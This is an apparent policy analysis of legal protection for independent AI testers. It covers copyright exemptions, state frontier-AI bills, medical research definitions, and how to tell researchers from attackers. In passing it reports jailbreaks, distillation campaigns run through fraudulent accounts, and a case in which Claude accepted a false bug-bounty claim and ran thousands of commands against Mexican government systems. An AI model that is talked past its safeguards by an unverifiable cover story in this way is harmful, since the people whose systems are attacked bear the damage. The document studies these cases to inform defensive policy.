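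The Register did not have to decide how serious these risks were, and the proceeding produced little evidence about them. The disc-licensing bodies warned of piracy, but she found that their concerns did not seem to apply once she had limited the request to online AI services. She cited no case in which an attacker had used a research exemption to escape liability.

The two arguments against an exemption conflict. If section 1201 does not prohibit jailbreak prompts, it does not restrain attackers who use them, so exempting researchers would take no protection away from developers. The worry about attackers is a stronger objection to a law that overrides contracts, and strongest against a promise to keep accounts open, because closing an account is the fastest way for a developer to stop an attack. A lawsuit may take years and is little use against someone the company has not identified.

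The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian of Congress cannot grant exemptions from Section 1201's separate bans on supplying circumvention tools. An exemption might therefore let the doorbell's owner break its encryption, but it would not let her distribute software that does the same for other people. This limit makes any exemption less dangerous, because criminals could not use it to sell such tools, but also less useful, because honest researchers might find it harder to check one another's work.

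### The 2027 copyright cycle

The Register had encouraged researchers to try again in the next three-year cycle, now under way, if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their research. On 28 October 2026 the Office published a notice that sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must submit comments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

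It is unclear whether any of the ten classes concerns AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, names six: captioning, disc playback, removing content-recognition software from smart televisions, two about video games, and repair. None of these concerns AI testing, but one of the other four might, and the Office's summary page does not list the classes. If none does, researchers have missed this cycle, because petitions closed on 24 August and the resulting exemptions will run until October 2030.

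Gayed reports that the Office also confirmed in the notice that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets researchers at non-profit institutions get past digital locks to compile training data for AI models. The exemption helps people who build models for academic work, but it does not address testing a company's chatbot.

The Register intends to recommend renewing the security-research exemption. The exemption for repairing medical devices is the only one she will not renew automatically. Manufacturers and entertainment groups opposed it with new evidence, so its supporters now have to argue for it again. An AI exemption could face the same challenge every three years, so a university planning a long project could not fully rely on it.

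### Ten state measures on frontier AI

In August 2026 the security-research group Disclose.io examined ten measures on the most capable AI models across seven states. Four were already law. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of the measures regulates researchers or creates a new offence for them. They put duties on large developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. None contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

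The survey mainly covers people who use AI to test other systems, such as a security consultant who asks a model to interpret a scan of a client's network. People who test the AI itself are a different group, though both groups can look like attackers to a developer.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Cyber risk that developers must plan for | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
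| Illinois HB 3506 | In committee since April 2025 | The same | The same |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act | Law | A cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Law | The same, with authorised access left out of the definition of a cyberattack | The same |
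| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Bill | Does not name cyberattacks | 25 deaths |

Michigan's wording is the broadest. "Assisted by" would include a person who asked a model for help with one step, whether or not that person had permission to test the target. The bill's definition of deployment excludes developing and "evaluating the foundation model", which, according to Disclose.io, protects a laboratory that tests its own model but not a researcher who uses the model to test somebody else's system.

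The Californian wording leaves out work that a human directs. But a consultant may, with a client's consent, let an AI agent scan the client's network overnight without meaningful human oversight. Only the high threshold of harm keeps such a job out of the category.

Connecticut deals with this better. Under its law, access is a cyberattack only if it is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and also corrupts data or systems or makes them harder to use. The overnight scan would not qualify, because the client authorised it. An ordinary jailbreak would probably not qualify either, even without the developer's permission, since getting a model to produce forbidden text does not damage data or disable a system. But the definition only covers which risks developers should plan for, so a developer in Connecticut can still refuse a consultant's request or close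 a jailbreaker's account.

Disclose.io infers that these laws could make it harder for legitimate testers to get help from AI models. A developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the measures give it no reason to check first whether the user has permission. Developers plan around abilities that could in theory cause a billion dollars of damage, though no authorised test comes near that. They may therefore restrict those abilities for everyone, including a consultant with a signed contract.

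Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference about how companies will behave. It is plausible, but developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before lawmakers drafted these measures, so it would be hard to tell which refusals the laws had caused. Developers have also begun to relax safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity, which reduces the problem for established firms. The inference probably also applies to people who test AI models, because a tester who keeps asking a model for malware to see when its safeguards fail will look like the risk that the developer has promised to reduce.

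An exemption from copyright or anti-hacking law would not make a model answer the consultant's question. The state could help more directly by saying that a developer meets its duty by taking reasonable steps to check a user's authorisation. Connecticut's definition would be a good starting point for this rule.

### Whether unlikely liability still deters

Researchers reply that a law can deter them even if they would probably win in court, because they would still have to pay for a defence. NTIA found this convincing and accepted academics' statements that section 1201 discouraged them, apart from any risk of losing an account. It also argued that the statute still matters when a contract bans the same conduct, because breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty, and a researcher might be willing to risk that penalty but not liability under the statute.

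The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it in 2024 was weak. The Register wanted a concrete example of research that section 1201 had stopped, even one without a lawsuit or threatening letter, and she found none. The Hacking Policy Council cited the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, which offered only indirect signs, such as the petition for an AI exemption itself. The Register rightly pointed out that a petition is not evidence of the problem it describes. The record also contained several published studies in which researchers had attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble.

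The lack of examples does not prove that nobody was deterred, but the academics could have described an abandoned project without naming the person involved. A future petition will need that kind of detail.

The ruling has probably reduced the uncertainty about section 1201, because university lawyers can now read an official explanation of why a jailbreak prompt is unlikely to count as circumvention. Researchers have nothing as specific for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although Geiger and Chopra wrote after the ruling that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. Clear guidance from the department would be quicker than a new statute and would not protect attackers, but private companies could still sue.

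The best-documented harm in the 2024 record came from a company's control of its own service. *Masterkey*, a study by Gelei Deng and colleagues, compared how well jailbreaks worked on popular chatbots. It left Baidu's Ernie out of the main experiment and tested it only on a small scale, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. The study does not mention section 1201, and an exemption from it would not have stopped Baidu from suspending the accounts.

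## What counts as research: the lesson of medicine's quality-improvement dispute

A safe harbour for research works only if someone can decide what counts as research. American medicine has had a legal definition for decades, because research on people needs safeguards that ordinary treatment does not. Hospitals, universities and regulators still disagree about how far that definition covers quality improvement, which is work to improve care at a particular institution. In 2007 that disagreement interrupted a project that had sharply reduced dangerous infections in Michigan.

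Hospitals often try to avoid the research label because it brings extra duties, whereas AI testers would seek it because it would bring protection. A definition of research that suits hospitals may therefore be a poor fit for testers.

### The federal definition

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (45 CFR 46.102(l), as reproduced in the art college MICA's policy).

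A project that meets this definition and gathers data from or about identifiable people usually needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and the arrangements for consent. The rules apply to federally supported research and to institutions that have promised to follow them more widely, but they exempt some categories of study.

The phrase "systematic investigation" causes the least trouble. California State University San Marcos's *Guidelines for Defining Systematic Investigation and Generalizable Knowledge* require a research question, organised and consistent data collection, and some analysis. A nurse who notices that a dressing keeps coming loose has not met these requirements, but she probably has if she counts loose dressings on two wards for a month and compares the totals.

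The phrase "designed to" refers to what the work was planned to do. A clinic that changes its appointment system to shorten queues may learn something other clinics could use, but it did not make the change for that purpose.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "generalizable knowledge". *The Ethics of Using Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care* (Lynn, Baily and colleagues, 2007) describes two readings. Very few improvement projects produce generalizable knowledge if an insight must apply to most similar situations, now and in the future, but almost all do if it need only apply to some other people or situations. The health department's proposed medical privacy rule defined knowledge as generalizable if it applied to people outside the population that the institution served. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the final rule dropped this definition.

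Lynn and her co-authors belonged to a group convened by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. They preferred to read the definition of research narrowly, as covering only work designed to increase "enduring knowledge" about human beings and their environment. Most of them earned part of their income from improving health care, so they had some interest in keeping review light. But they had also seen what review did to small projects, and the regulator was reading the definition as broadly as it could.

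### The Keystone project

Many intensive care patients have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart. Infections from these tubes may kill up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States, according to *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006). Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with Michigan's hospital association to reduce these infections in a project called Keystone. A federal agency paid for most of the project.

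The project asked staff to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers when inserting a catheter, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five. Keystone added ways to get staff to do them. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart and gave staff a checklist. Except in emergencies, colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, and each team regularly received its own infection figures.

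The analysis covered 103 intensive care units. Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Within three months the median was zero. The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

Keystone had no control group. Pronovost and his colleagues could not assign units at random because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before they began. The design therefore could not prove that the programme caused the fall. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of a later patient safety programme, notes that controlled research has since suggested the effect was probably real.

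Johns Hopkins's review board had declared the project exempt from the rules in advance. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* reports that shortly after the results appeared, the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rules, received an anonymous complaint. The university replied that its own part was exempt research and that the hospitals had been doing quality improvement.

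OHRP (2007) rejected both arguments that July, mostly by quoting the project's paperwork. The board had used an exemption for existing records, but the infection data did not exist when the application arrived. The application opened its aims with "We hypothesize that we can improve patient safety", and the box for human subjects research was ticked on the grant form. The published article referred to a "study intervention" and stated two hypotheses. Pronovost had also asked the board's permission before adding hospitals in Rhode Island. OHRP concluded that a project can be both quality improvement and research. It added that the university should have met the consent requirements for the staff as well as the patients, because both were subjects.

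By November, as OHRP (2007) acknowledged, the university had told Pronovost to suspend the project. The hospital association told its members not to resume collecting data or surveying staff until a review board had approved the work. The surgeon Atul Gawande, attacking the regulator in *The New York Times*, wrote that Johns Hopkins also had to halt its plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island (quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*).

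The hospitals could presumably have kept using the checklist as long as they stopped measuring its results for the project. A year earlier, in *The Ethics of Using QI Methods to Improve Health Care Quality*, the Hastings Center group (Baily, Bottrell and colleagues, 2006) had warned that burdensome review would encourage managers to change care without collecting data on the effects, or to leave bad practices alone.

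OHRP (2008) closed the case in a letter of 14 February. It agreed that the project had "evolved" and that Johns Hopkins was no longer doing human subjects research, because the hospitals now used the programme purely as care and passed on only data that did not identify patients. The original finding still stood. In a letter to the hospital association the same day, OHRP noted the association's promise to correct its "unintentional error" of classifying the first phase as quality work. OHRP added in both letters that the original study would probably have qualified for a quicker review and a waiver of consent.

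The next day, OHRP's acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said in a statement that the rules "should not have inhibited this activity", although they had done so for several months. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, observed that the decision changed less than it first seemed to.

It makes some sense to treat Keystone as research while nobody knew whether it would work on that scale, and as ordinary care afterwards. But federal funding had ended in September 2005 and the results had been in print for almost a year when the halt came, so it probably applied to work that had already become ordinary care.

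When Johns Hopkins planned to repeat the programme in other states, it arranged for hospitals to count infections for their own clinical purposes and share only the totals. Staff surveys would identify the hospital but not the person answering, according to a letter from HHS, the health department. Such arrangements protect privacy and also make the human-subjects rules less likely to apply.

### Testing the markers

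Many people once assumed that a plan to publish made a project research. In October 2000 a kidney specialist co-wrote an article about a project to improve dialysis for Medicare patients. His university found it in an audit of staff publications and told him he had taken part in unreviewed research. Baily and colleagues report that the Medicare agency had assured him the project needed no review by the university's board. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) disagreed, and the two agencies had still not settled the matter in 2006.

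If he had not published, the university would probably never have asked. The regulator later accepted that publication was a poor test of whether work is research. Guidance that HHS still posts calls the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion", because people publish accounts of many kinds of work besides research, and some research is never published. A rule based on publication would also discourage hospitals from sharing what they had learned.

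Random assignment is better evidence that a project is research. A team that divides patients by lottery to compare two treatments accepts some inconvenience to get a reliable answer. Lynn and colleagues list random assignment among their signs that a project is research as well as improvement, though they exclude lotteries used to allocate a scarce treatment fairly. They also list delaying feedback to staff to avoid biasing the results. Both signs are useful, but their absence is only weak evidence that a project isn't research. OHRP called Keystone research even though it had no random assignment and sent its teams regular feedback.

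The same list includes outside funding and giving key roles to researchers who have no lasting commitment to the place they study. Keystone had outside funding and research leaders from another state. But some projects that boards treat as quality improvement also have outside funding. A consortium of Michigan hospitals, funded by the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield, has published several studies of catheters in medical journals. *Association of Infectious Disease Physician Approval of Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter* followed patients in 42 hospitals. The University of Michigan's review board classed the project as "not-regulated" because its purpose was to measure and improve existing practice. The board gave the same status to *Midline vs Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter for Outpatient Parenteral Antimicrobial Therapy*, by which time the consortium had grown to 69 hospitals.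 Outside funding does not explain why Keystone was treated differently, but the difference may be justified because these studies observed treatment that doctors had already chosen, whereas Keystone introduced a programme.

Departure from usual practice is a hard test to apply, although it sounds firmer. The health department's example of improvement work that may be research is a project that introduces an untested treatment and collects evidence on how well it works. In Keystone, nobody doubted that staff should wash their hands. The open question was whether a checklist, a cart and regular figures would get a hundred intensive care units to do it, so the project could be classed as standard care because of its medicine or as an experiment because of its management.

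In 2000, David Casarett and two colleagues proposed a test based on how a project affects patients. They would review a project as research if most of its patients were not expected to benefit directly from the knowledge gained, or if it imposed extra risks or burdens to make the results generalizable.

The first criterion is hard to apply. A patient who has a catheter for four days benefits from cleaner care, but she has usually left before anyone calculates the quarterly infection rate. Read strictly, the criterion would classify much routine improvement as research. The second is clearer because it depends on what people have to bear for the sake of the findings. An extra blood test counts if it serves only the study, but not if a doctor would have ordered it anyway.

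Cretin, Keeler and Lynn (2000) replied that procedures of this kind could themselves put patients at risk and would hinder efforts to make care safer. They had a point about these drawbacks, but their reply is more about what should follow once a project is labelled research than about whether Casarett had correctly separated research from quality improvement.

An activity's risk alone does not show whether it is research. An anonymous questionnaire about job satisfaction can be research and endanger nobody, while a hospital that closes its evening clinic to save money may harm patients without doing research.

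Lynn and colleagues therefore wanted rules based on observable features of a project's design and setting, and warned against relying solely on the intentions of whoever started it. They expected some arbitrary results and mistakes, but thought that someone familiar with the rules should be able to classify most projects with confidence, and that institutions should have a procedure for the rest.

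### Regulating risk instead of the label

Another response is to make less depend on whether a project is labelled research. Baily and colleagues had already suggested this for quality improvement. Nurses comparing two standard ways of doing a routine procedure would need only their usual supervision. A larger project would go on a register. Any project that added more than minimal risk would need the patients' specific consent and a reviewer from outside the project.

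Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues, including Pronovost, took the argument further in *The Research-Treatment Distinction* (2013). They argued that the line between research and treatment is a poor guide to which patients need protection. A harmless comparison of two common treatments can be put through full review, while a hospital may introduce an unproven procedure with no outside check because nobody has called it a study. They would have oversight depend on the risks and burdens an activity adds, whether or not it is called research.

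Defenders of the distinction can answer that research creates a conflict of interest. A doctor treating a patient is supposed to want what is best for her. A researcher also wants her to enrol, stay in the study and follow its rules, and Baily and colleagues give this as the reason research needs voluntary, informed consent. The conflict exists even when the physical risk is small. Somebody also has to estimate that risk, and a hospital that wants to make a change has a reason to estimate it low.

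*Oversight on the borderline* (2015) takes a middle course. It proposes leaving minor, low-risk changes to local clinical or administrative leaders. Activities that go beyond routine improvement would first be classified as research or not, but would need independent oversight either way. This seems the most workable of the three approaches, because mislabelling an activity would no longer leave patients unprotected.

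The government could have settled the boundary when it revised the Common Rule. ACRP (2016), an association of clinical research professionals, noted that the proposed changes would better define quality assurance activities among the exclusions. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists the four activities that the revised rule says are not research: certain scholarly and journalistic work, certain public health surveillance, some collection of material for criminal justice, and certain national security operations. Quality improvement is not among them. The health department's older guidance on quality improvement remains in place, with a note that it still reflects the regulator's general thinking.

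### Facebook's emotion experiment

The Common Rule covers few private companies, because it applies to research that has federal funding or that an institution has promised to conduct under the rule. In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effects were tiny, but the study drew a strong reaction because nobody had asked the users for permission.

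The experiment closely fits the federal definition. It was systematic and used random assignment, and the paper presented its findings as knowledge about human emotion in general. But Facebook was a private company with no duty to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to examine the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal's editor later published a note of concern that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

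Internet companies constantly run such tests to see which version of a page keeps people reading. If a Facebook engineer had run the same experiment to increase advertising revenue and told nobody, there would have been no scandal and no editor's note. As with the kidney specialist, publishing brought the scrutiny. It would be perverse if companies learned from this to keep their experiments secret.

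A developer that tests two versions of a chatbot on its customers is experimenting on people, as Facebook was, and those people bear the risk. An outsider who types forbidden prompts into her own account is experimenting on a product and usually affects no other user. Medical ethics gives strong reasons to review the company's test, but much weaker ones to review hers.

### When people want the label

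None of the medical papers is about safe harbours or AI, so the comparison from here on is an inference from them. Keystone suggests that incentives strongly influence how people describe a project. The grant application to a federal research agency and the article for a medical journal both presented it as a study with hypotheses. After the complaint, when calling the project research would have meant a breach of the rules, the university described the hospitals' work as quality improvement. People stressed the description that suited the occasion, but they need not have been dishonest, because the project was both research and quality improvement.

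Medical regulators worry mainly about research that passes as something else, such as quality improvement. Under a safe harbour, a court or developer would worry instead that other activities might pass as research. Some of the markers that help medical regulators recognise research would be nearly useless for detecting those activities.

| Marker | In medicine, where the label brings duties | In a safe harbour, where it brings protection |
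|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Weak, because a hospital can call a study improvement | Weak, because an attacker can call an attack research |
| Plan to publish | Insufficient in either direction | Weak as a promise, because promising costs nothing |
| Systematic method | Required by the definition | Excludes accidental discoveries and admits organised attackers |
| Generalizable knowledge | Required, but disputed | Could exclude tests of a single product |
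| Independence from the institution | A sign of research | Separates outsiders from the developer's staff, but not from criminals |
| Added risk to other people | Helps decide how much review a project needs | Still useful, because it depends on conduct |

Requiring research to produce generalizable knowledge would do the most damage. A hospital that audits its own infection rate is doing quality improvement, since the result concerns one place. By the same reasoning, a tester who finds that one chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin has learned about one product, perhaps only the version on sale that week. Reid Southen and Gary Marcus's film stills also came mostly from one product, Midjourney. Such tests would not be research on the narrow reading that Lynn and colleagues preferred, while the broad reading would include them along with almost anything else a person could learn from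 a chatbot. It would be better for a safe harbour to leave the phrase out and name what the tester may look for, as Longpre and colleagues' draft does.

Requiring a systematic method would also exclude people a safe harbour should protect. Neither Kevin Liu, when he tried out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nor Southen began with a protocol. But a criminal group that tests a thousand jailbreaks by script and records which ones succeed would meet the requirement.

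The exclusion of journalism shows the danger of copying a definition from one setting to another. The revised Common Rule does not count journalism as research, so reporters need no review board approval before an interview. In a safe harbour, the same exclusion would deny them protection. A law that copied the whole federal definition would not cover Kevin Roose's published conversation with Bing. The Knight First Amendment Institute avoided this problem in its draft bill by naming journalism alongside research.

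Lynn and colleagues treat outsiders in leading roles as a sign of research because outsiders have less stake in the care of local patients. In AI testing, independence still has a narrower use, which is to reserve the protection for people who lack the developer's permission. A rule can do this by requiring that the developer not employ, pay or direct the tester. Meeting that requirement does not establish good faith, because someone who intends to steal from the developer can also be independent of it.

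Casarett's second criterion, whether anyone else bears an extra risk or burden so that the investigator can learn something, holds up best. A tester can judge this before she starts. Her work imposes little on others if she uses her own account and invented data. Sending a stranger a deceptive message through an AI assistant does impose something on that person, so she should need a better reason or a reviewer. Calling oneself a researcher doesn't help under this test, because the result depends on what the person does to others. Casarett used added burdens to identify research, but a safe harbour would have to use them to limit what protected research may do.

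OHRP's way of proving its case is also worth borrowing. It relied mainly on an application, a grant form and requests for amendments, nearly all written before anyone had complained, rather than trying to discover what Pronovost had privately intended. Records made before a dispute are harder to tailor to it, and an honest tester can easily keep them by noting what she is looking for and saving her prompts. Such records should count in her favour but not be compulsory, because people who find a flaw by accident have no plan to write down beforehand.

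Misclassifying research also has different consequences in medicine and AI testing. If a regulator wrongly decides that a study is quality improvement, patients may lose the chance to refuse to take part. If a court wrongly decides that a jailbreak was not research, an honest tester may be sued and others may stop testing. If the court wrongly accepts a jailbreak as research, an attacker may escape a claim for breach of contract, but would still be liable for data theft or fraud as long as the safe harbour did not cover those acts. For tests that endanger nobody else, these consequences favour a broad definition of research combined with firm limits on conduct.

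### When the developer gains from the label

Developers can also benefit from being called researchers. Michigan's bill on frontier models excludes a developer's evaluation of its own model from the definition of deployment. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act has broader exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another covers research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

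The first exemption has the familiar weakness of depending on purpose. Its "sole purpose" test suits a university that trains a small model to study how models learn. A company that hopes to sell a product later would struggle to meet the test honestly, but if it claimed the exemption anyway, an outsider would find it hard to prove what the company intended.

The second depends mainly on an event. A regulator can usually tell whether a company has put a model on the market, and the company cannot change the answer by describing its work differently. This makes it the more reliable design, for the same reason that Lynn and colleagues preferred observable features to intentions. A developer could still dispute how it applies to a system used only inside the company. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, but the developer might say that its engineers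 were only developing it.

Neither exemption in the AI Act helps independent testers much. The Act places its main duties on those who build, supply or use AI systems professionally, so a person who jailbreaks a chatbot has few duties to be exempted from. Independent testers also usually test systems after release, when the exemption for pre-market work no longer applies. If legislators copied the word "research" from the Act into a safe harbour without defining it further, developers could claim protection for their own internal testing.

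## Telling researchers from pretenders, and who decides

If a safe harbour benefits researchers, other people will falsely claim to be researchers. Somebody has to judge these claims, often quickly and when the claimants have prepared their stories. Recent cases involve rivals copying a model, a newspaper gathering evidence for a lawsuit, an extortionist who also collected bounties, and an attacker who told the model he was a bounty hunter. The newspaper probably deserves protection, but the others do not.

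### Rivals that copy a model

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

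In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, Lawfare reported. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and campaigns to seven Chinese labs in all. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes an official advisory of 8 September.

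Some of this copying used access meant for researchers. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened its checks on all three. As a result, real students and security researchers also face stricter checks.

A carelessly drafted safe harbour could also take away one of the developer's main legal claims. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether this kind of copying is theft if copyright does not protect a model's outputs. Without that protection, the developer has to rely more heavily on its terms of service, which a safe harbour would waive. The developer could still pursue the use of stolen credit cards and keys as fraud, but a rival that paid for its access might escape liability.

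The obvious remedy is to exclude anyone who uses the outputs to build a competing model, but excluding all training would go too far. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. An outsider who wanted to check this important safety claim would have to distil a model herself.

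### The New York Times and the hacking allegation

When OpenAI tried to have *The New York Times*'s copyright suit dismissed in 2024, it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The newspaper had prompted the model until it produced text that closely matched published articles.

In March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the New York Times's suit against OpenAI but let it go forward (Allyn, 2025, *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). His opinion, issued on 4 April, cited more than 100 pages of example outputs attached to the newspaper's complaint (IPWatchdog, 2025, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*). *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) explains that these examples, together with "widely publicized" infringement by users, were enough to sustain the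 claim that OpenAI had contributed to its users' infringement. The testing that OpenAI called hacking had therefore helped to defeat its motion to dismiss. But the judge was deciding only whether the newspaper had alleged enough to continue, so his ruling does not establish that the testing complied with OpenAI's terms or with anti-hacking law.

Unlike the other claimants, a litigant may be telling the truth about what she is doing. The newspaper, like Reid Southen, was testing an AI system for unlawful behaviour. But it also wanted to win damages, and a court that applied the Justice Department's definition strictly might hold that it had not used its findings "primarily" for safety.

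It would be fairer to protect litigants who meet the same conditions as other testers and keep a complete record, including failed attempts, than to exclude them. Someone preparing a lawsuit wants the worst outputs she can get, may prefer not to mention how many attempts they took, and has no wish to warn the developer. But the developer's lawyers can challenge all of this in court, and the testing itself endangers nobody. Excluding litigants would also let developers suppress evidence against themselves. Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 2 licence already ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

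### Extortionists and attackers with a cover story

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. The attacker may have been boasting, but the scheme is plausible because a company that receives a useful report cannot easily tell what else the sender has taken. HackerOne names extortion as its example of bad faith, and a written demand for money is usually enough to show it, but before the demand arrives an extortionist can look like any other bounty hunter.

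Claims Journal (2026) reports that another attacker, while breaking into Mexican government systems, got round Claude's safeguards by saying the work was for a bug bounty. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found a publicly accessible record of the conversations. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

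Anyone can type any claim into a chat window, and the model usually has no way to check it, so a judge should give it no weight in the claimant's favour. The judge should also be slow to hold a false claim against the claimant, because honest red teamers routinely lie to models as part of their tests. One may pose as a nurse, for example, to see whether a chatbot will reveal a lethal dose. Lying to the developer or to a review panel is much better evidence of bad faith.

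### How easy each signal is to fake

Requiring a university address keeps out casual liars but not determined ones, who can use someone else's identity. Anthropic describes a criminal who sent people to imitation identity-check pages, then took over their verified sessions once they had passed the real check. Similarly, anything a thief does with stolen account keys appears under the owner's name.

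Some attackers have real affiliations. One group targeted about fifty organisations and took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology business. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan, and one of them had interned at a Chinese security company. On paper, both would have looked like good applicants for a research exemption. Affiliation is still somewhat useful, because a university can answer questions about its members and discipline them.

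In an appendix to their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues sketch a form for registering research plans in advance. It would list the investigators, their institution, the key they use to access the model, the forbidden topics they intend to test and the dates. If the account later triggered an alarm, the developer would compare its activity with the form. Anyone can write a plausible plan in an hour, or faster with a chatbot, but registering it commits the applicant to it. Someone who registered a study of election misinformation and then spent a week asking for malware would have to explain why.

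Under the sketch, the developer could suspend unregistered testers, and the appendix describes an appeal only for people who had registered. The main proposal promises an appeal whenever a developer suspends public-interest research. A law should follow the main proposal, because people who find a fault by accident, as Tim Boucher said he did at Midjourney, have nothing to register. It should also keep registered plans confidential. According to Anthropic, the ShinyHunters affiliate apparently collected other people's bounty submissions to scout targets, and a public list of planned attacks on AI models would be at least as useful to attackers.

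The developer normally has its own record of a tester's prompts and the model's answers, so she can't easily fake what was said, even if she doctors her own notes. Her purpose is easier to disguise. Anthropic identifies distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, by its huge volume, repetitive prompts and concentration on a few valuable abilities. But evaluations are repetitive too, and they can also be large. DeepSeek's alleged share of the copying was just over 150,000 exchanges, and a researcher who asked a model 1,000 questions in 30 languages, five times each, would generate almost as many.

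One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. A red team might have run an identical experiment, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger copying campaign.

A single account's log can also look innocent even when the account is part of an enormous campaign. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, fewer than in many honest evaluations. Only someone who can compare accounts will see the pattern, and at present that is mainly the developer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three developers have begun to share information on suspected copying through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This should help them catch more campaigns, but a researcher whom one developer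 suspects by mistake could then have trouble with all three.

Reporting a flaw to the developer does not prove good faith, as the ShinyHunters affiliate's bounties show. But most attackers lose something by reporting, since the developer can then fix the flaw they were using. A rival that is still harvesting outputs, for example, has little reason to explain how. A report is the strongest evidence of good faith when the tester makes it before anyone has complained, gives enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and says which accounts she used.

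**Restraint in what a tester collects** is probably the best signal, because a thief can't show it without giving up the data he wants. A tester who needs to show that a model leaks private data can stop at the first record, while the Hunan group downloaded data in bulk. The developer can check its logs to see how much she took from the model, but not whether she later deleted it. A patient attacker could behave well for a month to earn trust, so early restraint should not excuse later misuse of the account.

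When researchers apply, they can only promise **not to sell their findings**. Afterwards, a developer can enforce this as a condition, since sales leave contracts and payments behind. The ban has to be narrow, because many honest testers live on bounties, salaries and consulting fees. It should cover selling a flaw to people who will exploit it, demanding money for silence, and selling the model's answers as training data. Anthropic says that labs already buy records of conversations with American models from resellers, who often save them without the users' knowledge.

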